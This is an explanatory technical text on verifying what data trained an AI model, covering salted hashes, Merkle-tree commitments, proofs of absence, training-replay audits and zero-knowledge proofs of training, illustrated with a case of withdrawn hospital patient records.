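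An operator cannot vouch for training that happened outside its environment. The developer could bring in a model already trained on the withdrawn patients' records, or take the finished model away and train it further on them. The import log should show any model the developer brought in. To make later training detectable, the operator can publish a hash of the model it released, which a hospital can compare with the hash of its installed copy. If the two differ, the hospital knows that the developer has changed the model, but not what data it used. A hospital that uses the model only through the developer's website cannot make this comparison because it has no copy of the model.

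## What does a cryptographic commitment to a dataset prove?

A developer that knows what an auditor will search for could change its files before the search. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The developer publishes a short value computed from the whole dataset, and anyone who later checks the data against that value can tell if a record has changed. If the developer computes the value properly, it reveals nothing about the patients in the dataset.

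### Hashes and salts

Developers compute this value from hashes, the same short fingerprints that a hospital can sign in a delivery record. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives the same 32 bytes for the same file, and a completely different result if the file changes at all. In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) flipped a single bit in a 4,339-byte file, and the start of its hash changed from 966638ee to 351a68de. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Researchers found such a pair for an older function, SHA-1, in 2017, so a commitment that must last for decades needs a carefully chosen function.

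A good commitment is both *hiding* and *binding*, as *ZKPROV* (2025), a paper on dataset provenance, explains. Hiding means the published value reveals nothing about the data. Binding means the developer cannot later pass off different data as the original. A plain hash is binding, but it does not hide data that an outsider can guess.

Suppose a record contains only a date of birth, a sex and one of 10,000 diagnosis codes. A century has about 36,500 possible birth dates, so there are about 730 million possible records. A computer that computes ten million hashes a second could try them all in 73 seconds and find the record whose hash matches. Staff at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warn that this kind of guessing can reveal a Social Security number from its hash within seconds. Longer records are safer, but someone who already knows most of a patient's record only has to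 guess the rest.

To prevent anyone from guessing a record and checking the guess against its hash, the developer hashes the record together with a *salt*, a long random number that is kept secret. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced training, uses 256-bit salts, which are far too long to guess. To open the commitment, the developer gives the auditor the record and its salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. Each record needs its own salt, because anyone who saw one opened record would learn a shared salt and could start guessing the other records.

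According to guidelines from the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, salted hashes are personal data, so data protection law still applies to them. The guidelines add that unsalted hashes are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that is very hard to alter). Once the organisation deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to a person. This helps a patient who wants the hospital to erase her data, but it also means that no auditor can ever open that entry. A developer should therefore delete a salt only when it has a dated withdrawal notice from the hospital, because otherwise it could destroy evidence and claim to be protecting privacy.

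### From a million records to one hash

In the hospital case, a list of 1,048,576 hashes would take up about 34 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash. The developer computes a salted hash of each record to form the leaves of the tree. It then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, producing 524,288 hashes, and repeats the process until only one hash, called the root, remains after 20 rounds. Changing any record changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root.

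If the auditor wants to check that a record belongs to the committed dataset, the developer supplies the record, its salt, its position and 20 hashes from elsewhere in the tree. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash the record with its salt to get the leaf.
2. Hash the leaf together with the first supplied hash, which belongs to its neighbour. This gives the hash one level up.
3. Combine that with the next supplied hash, and continue until all 20 are used up.
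4. Compare the result with the published root.

The 20 hashes, at 32 bytes each, total 640 bytes, and a dataset twice as large would need only one more hash. The developer gains nothing by supplying false hashes, because they would lead to the wrong root. Tadi and colleagues verified 1,000 proofs from a smaller tree in about 10 milliseconds.

The developer can also commit to its claims about each record. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each leaf covers the record's source, its licence and a hash that identifies how the developer prepared it. If the developer hashed these details separately from the clinical data, with separate salts, it could show the auditor the stated permission without revealing the diagnosis. The auditor could then compare that permission with the hospital's signed delivery record.

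### Proving that a patient is absent

If the leaves are unordered, the developer must open all of them to prove that a patient is absent. Sorting them by patient identifier avoids this. Suppose patient 480112 has withdrawn. The developer opens the identifiers in two leaves, 480109 and 480115, and shows that the leaves are adjacent in the tree. An entry for 480112 would have to lie between them, so the tree contains none. This takes two inclusion proofs, or 1,280 bytes of hashes. Proofs for all 12,000 patients would need about 15 megabytes.

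The proof works only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could put the patient's record at the far end, and the two neighbours would look the same. An operator with access to the full dataset, such as a trusted research environment, should rebuild the tree and check the order, which software can do in one pass. The developer could also have given the patient an invented identifier, which the operator could rule out only by comparing every identifier with the hospitals' delivery lists.

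Proofs of absence also reveal that other patients are in the dataset. The auditor learns that 480109 and 480115 are in the training data, and so that each attended one of the four hospitals. Proofs for 12,000 people could expose up to 24,000 others, or 2.3% of the dataset, and someone free to ask about any identifier could eventually list everyone in it. One precaution is to replace the identifiers with codes computed using a secret key and sort by the codes. The auditor couldn't tell whose codes the neighbours' were, but anyone with the key still could.

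A more complex kind of commitment, a zero-knowledge set, avoids the leak by showing whether an item is in a set without revealing anything else about the set. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) used one to check a company's training samples against a bank's list of authorised records. Each check added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. If proofs of absence are as large and take as long, checking the 12,000 patients would add 240 megabytes and less than a minute.

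### Fixing the date

A commitment restricts the developer only once it is published. If the developer publishes the root after a patient complains, it may have removed her record the day before. In the earlier example, a patient withdrew on 10 April and training began on 1 May. The developer should remove her record, build the tree and publish the root before 1 May, and publish a new root if it changes the data later. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes that, before training, developers publish one hash covering the dataset's root, the model's design and its starting weights.

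The date has to come from someone else, because a developer could backdate a page on its own website. One solution is a public append-only log, whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or reorder them without detection. Such logs already record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the log is itself a Merkle tree whose root the operator signs. When the log grows, the operator can prove that the new tree contains every old entry unchanged. In the specification's example of a log that grows from three entries to seven, this proof is four hashes long.

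*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. The log service checks the signature, records the statement and returns a signed receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt offline, even years later. If the statement is confidential, the developer can register only its hash. A dishonest service might show different logs to different people, and registering the root with two independent services would reduce that risk. The root could also go on a blockchain. Tadi and colleagues tried this on a local test network, where recording a root used 252 times less gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, than recording 1,000 separate hashes.

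A receipt proves that the root existed by a certain date. Training may already have started by then, so the auditor also needs dated evidence from the training run. A developer could also register several roots, such as one for a clean dataset and one for the dataset it really used, and later produce whichever is convenient. Birkholz and colleagues warn that organisations can choose which statements to register, but anyone with access to the log can read everything an organisation has registered. Each entry should therefore name the model it belongs to, and the auditor should ask the developer to explain every entry for that model.

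### Opening records at random

Once the root is public, the auditor can choose positions in the tree at random, ask the developer to open those records, and check each one with the hospital. This resembles sampling consent forms, except that the developer can no longer remove a bad record after learning which ones the auditor wants. The auditor counts any record the developer cannot open as a failure. The auditor must see the committed content, because a developer that had lost or altered a record could still supply the old hash.

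The developer must not be able to predict the sample, and outsiders may worry that the auditor chose it to suit one side. Xia and colleagues' design for auditing training steps addresses both problems. After the developer has sealed its records, the auditor takes the next number from a public source of randomness and combines it with the sealed hash to select what to check. Anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm the selection. Their prototype drew its random numbers locally, so they have not yet tested the design with a public source.

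If *t* of the *N* records lack permission, a random sample of *c* records misses all *t* with a probability of roughly (1 − *c*/*N*)ᵗ. The table applies this formula to the hospital case.

| Records without permission | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,486 (1%) | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,049 (0.1%) | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 2.8% | about 31,000 |
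| 1 | 0.03% | about 996,000 |

Opening a random sample of records can therefore support a claim that nearly all the records are permitted, but it is almost useless for finding a single forbidden record among a million. If the auditor knows whose record to look for, a proof of absence is far better. If nobody knows, the only reliable method is to check every record.

### What a commitment cannot show

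A developer can commit to false data. If Surgisphere had published a root for its database, any invented patient in it would have passed the inclusion check. Tadi and colleagues explicitly exclude data that was already wrong when its owner computed the root.

The origin claim is stronger if each hospital commits to its own delivery and signs the root. The auditor can then check an opened record against both the hospital's tree and the developer's. But cleaning a record changes its hash, so the auditor would also need a signed statement from the developer linking the old version to the new one. The permission claim depends on the consent forms and contracts themselves, regardless of what the leaf contains about them.

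A commitment alone can't prove the use and completeness claims, because the developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. It could leave the 12,000 patients out of the tree, prove that each one is absent, and still train on their records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer who produces all the commitments itself could even invent consistent commitments for a training run that never took place. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the committed data produced the model. Sharma's protocol combines a proof of correct training with the check against the bank's list, but it uses two kinds of commitment and has to assume that both cover the same data.

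### Edited copies

Hashes are also a poor way to search for copies of a text. If a developer changes one comma in a novel, the hash changes completely, and a proof that the original is absent is still valid even though the dataset contains the altered copy. This can happen without dishonesty, because converting a file to plain text or removing page numbers also changes the hash. Patient records have a similar problem if the hospital and the developer write dates differently.

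An auditor can remove some of these differences by requiring a standard form before hashing, such as lower-case text without punctuation. Hashing short fragments as well as whole documents also helps, because an edit then affects only the fragments around it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a similar approach in a system that records what goes into a model during training. For each batch of data, the system stores a secure hash and also a rolling hash, which software can update with little computation as it moves along a text, so that a verifier can check fragments. The whole system slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

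Similarity matching counts how many fragments of two documents match exactly. For example, a 1,000-word article contains 996 overlapping runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 991 of 1,001 distinct runs, a similarity of 99% (assuming no run repeats). The auditor could set a threshold, such as 80%, and read every document that scores above it.

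A developer can defeat this test by changing every fifth word. Every run of five words then contains a changed word, so the similarity falls to zero even though 80% of the text is the same. Comparing shorter runs would catch this but would produce more false matches, because unrelated texts share common phrases. Runs of either length would miss paraphrases and translations. Medical records can produce false matches even with longer runs, since two patients who came in for the same routine test may have almost identical entries.

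Similarity matching also conflicts with salting. If the developer published unsalted hashes of fragments, a novelist could look up her own sentences, but anyone could also use the hashes to test guesses about a patient. With salts, someone who holds the data must run the search for her, or the developer must answer it with a cryptographic proof. An edited copy can be anywhere in the tree, even a sorted one, so the search must cover every document. The auditor's report should give the method and the threshold, as in "No document shared more than 20% of its five-word runs with the novel." Another auditor could check that result, but the search cannot show that the novel is not in the data.

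## How can an auditor check that the declared data produced the model?

In the hospital case, the developer could leave the 12,000 withdrawn patients out of its committed dataset and still train on their records. To detect this, an auditor has to connect the committed data to the finished model. Choi and colleagues named this problem *proof of training data*, which they define as a procedure for a developer to convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced particular model weights. An honest developer should nearly always pass, and one that declares a false dataset should nearly always fail.

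The developer gives the auditor a training record, which contains the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The record has to meet two conditions:

- *Uniqueness*: the developer cannot find a second dataset that would also lead to this model through honest training.
- *Faithfulness*: if training on the declared data could not have produced the checkpoints, the auditor can detect that.

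Without the first condition, a developer could easily keep all its training data out of the record by falsely presenting its finished model as the random starting point of a run.

An auditor could repeat the whole training run to check that the declared data produced the model, but this is too expensive to do routinely. Two runs on ordinary hardware also rarely give identical weights, so the result would differ slightly from the original. In practical methods, the auditor instead repeats a small part of the training or looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints.

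### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the idea of a checkable training record in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), so that a developer could prove it owned a model by showing that it had done the work of training it. The record lists the checkpoints, the data used to reach each one, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints, starting where the weights changed most, and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.

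The first version of proof-of-learning was not secure. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers showed that a cheat could use little computation to generate false records that would pass. Proof of training data is also a harder problem, because proof-of-learning only has to stop people who want to use less computation than honest training requires, whereas a developer hiding stolen data may be willing to use more.

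*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea for government inspections. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in memory, and the developer would have to explain each snapshot with a training record. The developer could not hide a run, because the evidence would come from the chips. But governments would also have to track who owns large numbers of these chips.

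Chan and colleagues propose a public data trust and would use proof-of-learning to check that companies had trained only on its data. The verifier would first test whether the starting weights look random, since a company might have trained the model on its own data beforehand.

### The tests of 2023

In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer cannot freely choose the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every record, joins these hashes to a number of its own choice, and hashes the result to produce a *seed*. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the records. An auditor who has the hashes can recompute the seed and check both. If the developer later drops one record from the declared dataset, the seed and the whole order change, and the new order no longer fits the checkpoints. The scheme does not work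 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because that data does not exist before training starts.

The auditor then replays selected stretches of training. Starting from one checkpoint, the auditor trains on the declared records in the declared order and measures how far the result is from the next reported checkpoint. Choi and colleagues divide this distance by how far the weights moved during the stretch. If the weights moved 100 units and the replay ends 2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 2%. Replaying a correctly reported stretch several times shows how much error the auditor should tolerate.

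Replay is expensive. In the main experiment, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, so replaying one stretch costs about 5.6% of the whole run. The memorisation test is much cheaper, and an auditor can apply it to every stretch. It uses the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the score is:

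*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss of *W* on held-out passages) − (loss of *W* on *d*)

The held-out passages are passages the developer did not train on. If the average loss on them is 3.2 and the loss on a declared passage is 2.9, the declared passage's score is 0.3. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then fall gradually as the model forgets it.

Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. An auditor who sampled 1% of the passages could run the memorisation and data-order tests with 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, not counting any replay.

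The memorisation test exposed several kinds of false record. When the researchers joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the later checkpoints showed no memory of the passages before the join. When they faked checkpoints by blending two real ones, the expected jumps in memorisation were missing. The test also gave a close upper limit on how much of the declared data a developer had skipped.

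The memorisation test could not detect additions. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added code, equal to 5% of the data, to a single stretch of training. The memorisation scores looked normal, but the weights had moved unusually far during that stretch, so the auditor knew where to replay, and the replay confirmed the addition. But Choi and colleagues accept that any test much cheaper than full retraining will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few records. In the hospital case, their tests could confirm that the developer used most of the million records, but not that it used none of the withdrawn ones.

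### Why honest replays differ

Replay would be more sensitive if the same training always gave the same weights. It usually doesn't, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100, then add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which it would round to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of processor combine the parts in different orders.

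One solution is to fix the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that was trained this way on 400 billion tokens with 48 processors. Anyone can replay a training step on different hardware, such as an Apple computer or a consumer graphics card, and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software.

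A typical step took the 48 processors 28 seconds, so one processor of the same kind would need roughly 22 minutes to replay it, and more than three and a half years to replay all 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check a few steps each. They can invite the public to do this because they have published all the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The four hospitals could not do the same because their data is private.

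The alternative is to allow for small differences. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) run the same honest training on several kinds of processor and measure the differences in the *gradients*, the directions in which training should adjust the weights. The largest differences set a limit, and an auditor rejects any replay whose gradients differ by more than that. The system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest replays, or at most 1.1% when the researchers reused a limit with different data or hardware. It added 14.3% to the computing required, not counting the initial measurements.

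Su and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew the boundary and tried to change particular answers of the model without crossing it. The attacker failed against their method in every setting, but succeeded in at least one setting against proof-of-learning and in at least one against the 2023 tests.

Xia and colleagues object that any tolerance lets a cheat build up small changes that each stay within the limit. Results from Su and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen limit leaves little room to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour. However, the completeness claim in the hospital case is about whether a patient's record was included at all. One extra record in a batch of 1,024 might change the gradients by less than the limit, while an exact replay would very probably reveal it. An auditor searching for a few patients' records therefore has good reason to use exact replay, even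 though it is more demanding.

### Sealing the record before choosing the steps

An auditor that can afford to replay only some steps must prevent the developer from preparing for those steps. ReplayAudit, the system that Xia and colleagues designed for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, does this in four stages:

1. *Commit.* Before training, both sides fix the starting model, the settings and the dataset. At each step the provider computes a salted hash covering the batch, the state of the training and the measurements it reports, and links it to the previous hash. It also saves regular checkpoints, which include everything needed to resume training as well as the weights.
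2. *Seal.* When training ends, the provider combines the hashes into one sealed record, and the auditor acknowledges it.
3. *Sample.* Only then does the auditor obtain the random numbers that decide which steps to check.
4. *Replay.* For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, trains up to that step and compares the results with the record. A missing file counts as a failure.

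Suppose that *k* of the *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* steps at random. The chance of picking at least one false step is:

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

Here C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor has a 10/200, or 5.0%, chance of finding a single false step. With five false steps, the chance of missing all of them is 190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196, or 77.2%, so the chance of finding at least one is 22.8%. With ten false steps, the chance of finding at least one is 40.9%. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of five false steps, the auditor would need to check 74 steps, more than a third of the run.

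The odds can be better than this, because the auditor also replays the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. Xia and colleagues calculated that, with a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks would have a 55% chance of covering at least one of the five false steps in their 200-step experiments.

The researchers also tried to improve the odds by focusing on suspicious steps. Their system ranks steps by sudden changes in the loss and by how much the weights change, then takes about 80% of its sample from the top 15%, or all the steps in that group if there are too few to make up that share. The table gives results for 100-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each case, the researchers chose the smallest number of checks that gave at least a 90% chance of picking a false step.

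| False steps | Checks with random sampling | Checks with guided sampling | Effect of guidance on audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with weight changes scaled up fourfold | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| 10 with weight changes scaled up fourfold | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 with the weight update skipped | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

Guidance helped when the false steps stood out, but none of the skipped updates reached the top 15%, so the auditor gained nothing from its 15 checks there. The researchers could choose the right number of checks only because they had planted the faults themselves. A real auditor would not know how many faults there were or whether they stood out. Training on a few extra hospital records would probably look much like training on the others, so random sampling seems safer there.

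Statistical checks alone are even less reliable. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) combined a statistical check of the reported gradients with replay of random training segments, and tested both on small models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. None of their statistical detectors could distinguish a fake run from an honest one when the cheat skipped the training and copied statistics from a genuine run, but replay caught the fake. If a fraction *f* of the segments is fabricated, *k* random checks find at least one fabricated segment with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ, or 89% when *f* is 20% and *k* is 10. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier also had to train a reference model.

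Xia and colleagues tested ReplayAudit on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, by fine-tuning it for 100 steps and planting three faults. A random audit of ten steps included one of the faults, where the provider had falsely reported no change in the weights, and rejected the run. The audit took about 145 seconds and the training about 363. Exact replay also required the provider to use slower, deterministic software and keep the records, which added 13% to 50% to the training time for models of this size.

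Suppose the developer in the hospital case trains once through its 1,048,576 records in batches of 1,024, which takes 1,024 steps. If it spread the 12,000 withdrawn records over every step, an exact replay of any one step would expose the developer. If it put them all into 12 steps, ten random checks would include at least one of those steps about 11% of the time, and 100 checks about 71% of the time. The auditor should also check that every record in an opened batch belongs to the committed dataset. The ReplayAudit prototype confirms only that the batch matches its own hash, so a developer could openly include a withdrawn patient in a batch and still pass.

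### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma run the replay on the developer's own machine during training. Their system, Training Witnesses, writes a signed entry for each step and chains it to the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Each entry contains hashes of the batch, along with fingerprints of the weights and hashes of the optimiser's state from before and after the step. (The optimiser is the software that turns gradients into weight changes.) The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, which prevents the developer from swapping in a different model between steps.

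Copying all the weights at every step would slow training down too much, so the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrower table and hashes the result. This is like recording several weighted totals for a long row of numbers. With 20 totals, a cheat must change at least 21 numbers in a coordinated way to keep every total the same, and a replay is more likely to find such a widespread change.

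After recording each step, the system decides at random whether to replay it. In the experiments it replayed 1% of steps. Liu and Sharma report that, when changes were spread evenly through the run, the system was almost certain to detect data added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But at that replay rate, a developer that altered only 12 steps would escape detection with a probability of 0.99¹², or 89%. The developer gets only one attempt, because the verifier registers each run in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

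Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. For the largest, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can check the finished chain on one core of an ordinary processor.

The weak point is the program that signs the entries and chooses which steps to replay, because it holds secret keys and runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to hide the keys, a technique called white-box cryptography, and they assume that the developer cannot copy its code, change it undetected or imitate its behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the developer could sign a complete record of training that never took place. The developer can study the program for as long as it likes, so a court should not accept the assumption without independent attempts to break it.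 Liu and Sharma describe their protection of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort".

The paper also describes a stronger version, in which the signing program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software produces a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly, so nobody has to trust the scrambling. The paper uses the scrambled program because it is faster, and the overheads of 1.19 and 1.11 apply to the scrambled program.

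Even a perfect chain covers only the training it records, not what the model learned before or afterwards. The system proves nothing about the starting weights, which the verifier needs to have. To guard against later training, Chan and colleagues suggest giving a hash of the verified weights to the company whose computers will run the model. The company would then refuse to run any other version. This does not help if the developer runs the model on its own computers.

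### Who may see the batches

Replay normally requires the developer to show its batches and checkpoints to whoever does the checking. Xia and colleagues' auditor inspects both, and Su and colleagues state that their system does not keep data private during a dispute. In the hospital case, replaying 100 steps would expose 102,400 patients' records, almost 10% of the total, as well as the batches between each checkpoint and the chosen step. An auditor sampling consent forms needs only a few hundred records. The checkpoints are also sensitive because they can retain traces of recent records, which the memorisation test relies on.

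One option is to rely on a trusted auditor. Chan and colleagues propose that the public trust either do the replay in secret or hire outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy. This might be enough for licensed novels. For medical records, the auditor would also need a legal basis for processing the patients' data, and people outside the audit would have to trust the auditor's report of the result.

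The replay could also take place in a closed facility. Choi and colleagues suggest a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The auditor would hold only hashes of the data and weights, and the developer would supply the full files inside the cluster. A trusted research environment that already holds the training files would suit this well because it would not need another copy. Its staff could run the replay without reading any records and release only each step's number and whether it matched.

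However, the facility would need the same type of processor and the same software as the original training to run ReplayAudit's exact replay, which could be expensive for a large model. Choi and colleagues mention a way to reduce the cost. The auditor chooses a stretch of training and asks the developer to repeat it on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor then picks a shorter stretch within it, and they can repeat this until the stretch is short enough for the auditor to replay.

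A third option is to replay the training inside protected hardware, which keeps the data hidden even from the machine's operator. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model that it wants to keep secret. The company divides the model's layers into blocks, records the numbers that pass between blocks, and sends the customer hashes of these records. Later, the protected hardware repeats the calculations for selected blocks and compares the results with the records. Because each block is small, the main training can run on ordinary processors. The customer does not see the model but has to trust the hardware.

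Replay cannot detect invented patients in any of these arrangements, so the auditor still needs the hospitals to confirm that the records are theirs. A developer could avoid opening the batches by providing a zero-knowledge proof for each chosen stretch. Xia and colleagues leave that for future work, because a single proof would have to cover the calculation, its link to the sealed hashes and the membership of every record in the committed dataset.

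## Can zero-knowledge proofs answer questions about data nobody else sees?

An auditor who replayed 100 training steps in the hospital case would see almost a tenth of the patients' records. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to see any of them. The developer runs an agreed calculation on the hidden data, then publishes the answer with a mathematical proof that it is correct. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the data except the answer.

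### How a proof can convince without revealing anything

Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. After 20 rounds, the game has the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof:

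- *Completeness*: an honest prover can convince the verifier. If the colours differ, Ann is right every time.
- *Soundness*: a dishonest prover almost always fails. If the colours were the same, Ann would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Ben already knew when he had swapped the balls, so he doesn't find out which one is red.

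A video of the game would not convince a court, because Ann and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Proofs for auditing models therefore usually replace Ben's random choices with a hash of what the prover has already committed to. Anyone can check such a proof later without the prover present, which Sharma considers essential when the auditor is a court or a regulator.

For training, the developer must prove that a committed model results from a given training procedure on a committed dataset. The procedure and the two commitments are public, while the data, the weights and all the intermediate numbers stay secret. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a method that combines many decision trees, defines soundness to mean that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the procedure produces that model.

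### Why training is slow to prove

A proof system checks equations between whole numbers, so the developer first has to rewrite every training operation as such equations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues arrange the numbers in a grid and use three kinds of rule: two cells must be equal, some cells in a row must match an entry in a prepared table, or a formula applied to a row must give zero.

To show that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, for example, the developer proves that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, so that *c* equals one of them, and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. Division takes more work. To show that *a* divided by *c* rounds to *b*, the developer proves that

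2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, where 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For 7 divided by 4, the left side is 18 and the right side is 8 × 2 + 2, so the rounded answer is 2.

Rounding needs this care because training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and crude rounding can erase them. Earlier systems rounded down. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded to the nearest number instead, one image classifier's top five guesses included the right label 70.4% of the time, up from 59.1%.

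The developer also has to convert fractions to whole numbers by multiplying them by a fixed scale factor and rounding. A larger factor is more precise but needs larger tables. Raising it from 4,096 to 32,768 increased the time to prove one training step on a single image from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds.

Proving one answer from a finished model means proving only the calculation that produced it. A training step also includes working out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusting the weights. Each step starts from the result of the last, and a long run can have millions of steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than a model's answers.

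### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit in 2024 to prove training and then answer questions about it. An audit has six steps:

1. The developer commits to each training example and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order of the examples, so that the developer cannot choose an order that distorts the model.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and produces a proof for each batch.
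4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Someone who wants an audit sends an *audit function*, a precise calculation to run on the data, the weights or both.
6. The developer runs the function on the committed material, and publishes the result with a proof that it did so correctly.

The researchers tested small image classifiers and a film recommender. The classifiers lost little accuracy from the switch to whole numbers:

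| Task | Training images | Ordinary arithmetic | ZkAudit's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers estimated that a developer could prove a whole training run for as little as $282 while staying within 1% of ordinary accuracy. They ran the full training but calculated the cost of the proofs without producing them all.

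Their copyright audit used the flower images. The developer computes a numerical description of each training image and proves that none is too similar to the description of the rightsholder's image. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per training image. At that rate, the same search through 1,048,576 images would cost about $111,000. A rightsholder cannot run a similarity search on salted hashes, so a proof like this is one of the few ways to get an answer without opening the data. The answer still depends on the function used to describe the images and the threshold for calling two images too similar.

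Audits that involve retraining cost more. To find out how the film recommender would have behaved with different inputs, the developer had to prove two training runs, which cost $8,456. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some developers consider a trade secret.

### Larger models, narrower proofs

Later researchers worked on much larger models, but most of them proved less about the training.

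| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Training steps, and the result of an audit function | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | Up to 328 seconds per step on one image |
| Kaizen | Training steps | Image classifier, 10 million | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning steps | Language model, 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step |
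| ZKPROV | A link between a model and a signed dataset record | Language model, 8 billion | 1.5 or 122 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on chosen text | Language model, 13 billion | 131 seconds (estimated) |

Kaizen, also from 2024, leaves the developer with a single proof, because each new proof also confirms the previous one. Sharma reports that the final proof is 1.63 megabytes however long the training lasts, and that a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds. But producing it is slow, at 15 minutes per training step. With Kaizen's batches of 16, one pass through the hospital case's records would take 65,536 steps, so the proof would take almost two years on one machine, even for a model far smaller than most language models.

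VeriLoRA avoids much of this work by proving only LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning in which the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving one step for a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take about three days. Such a proof could show a hospital how the developer adapted a language model to medical records, but not what data the original model was trained on.

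*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* aims to link a proof of fine-tuning to records of each item's source and licence. This is closer to what an auditor needs, because proving that a model was trained correctly on unidentified data does little to establish provenance. The paper also notes that the proof must cover the random selection of data and the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, which adds work that is easy to overlook.

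Some proofs do not cover training at all. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a proof of training, but it proves how well a finished model predicts a text. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. An unusually good score on a passage from a novel would suggest that the model had memorised it. The researchers added up the times for separate parts of the calculation rather than timing a complete proof. They warn against treating such a proof as a guarantee of the model's provenance.

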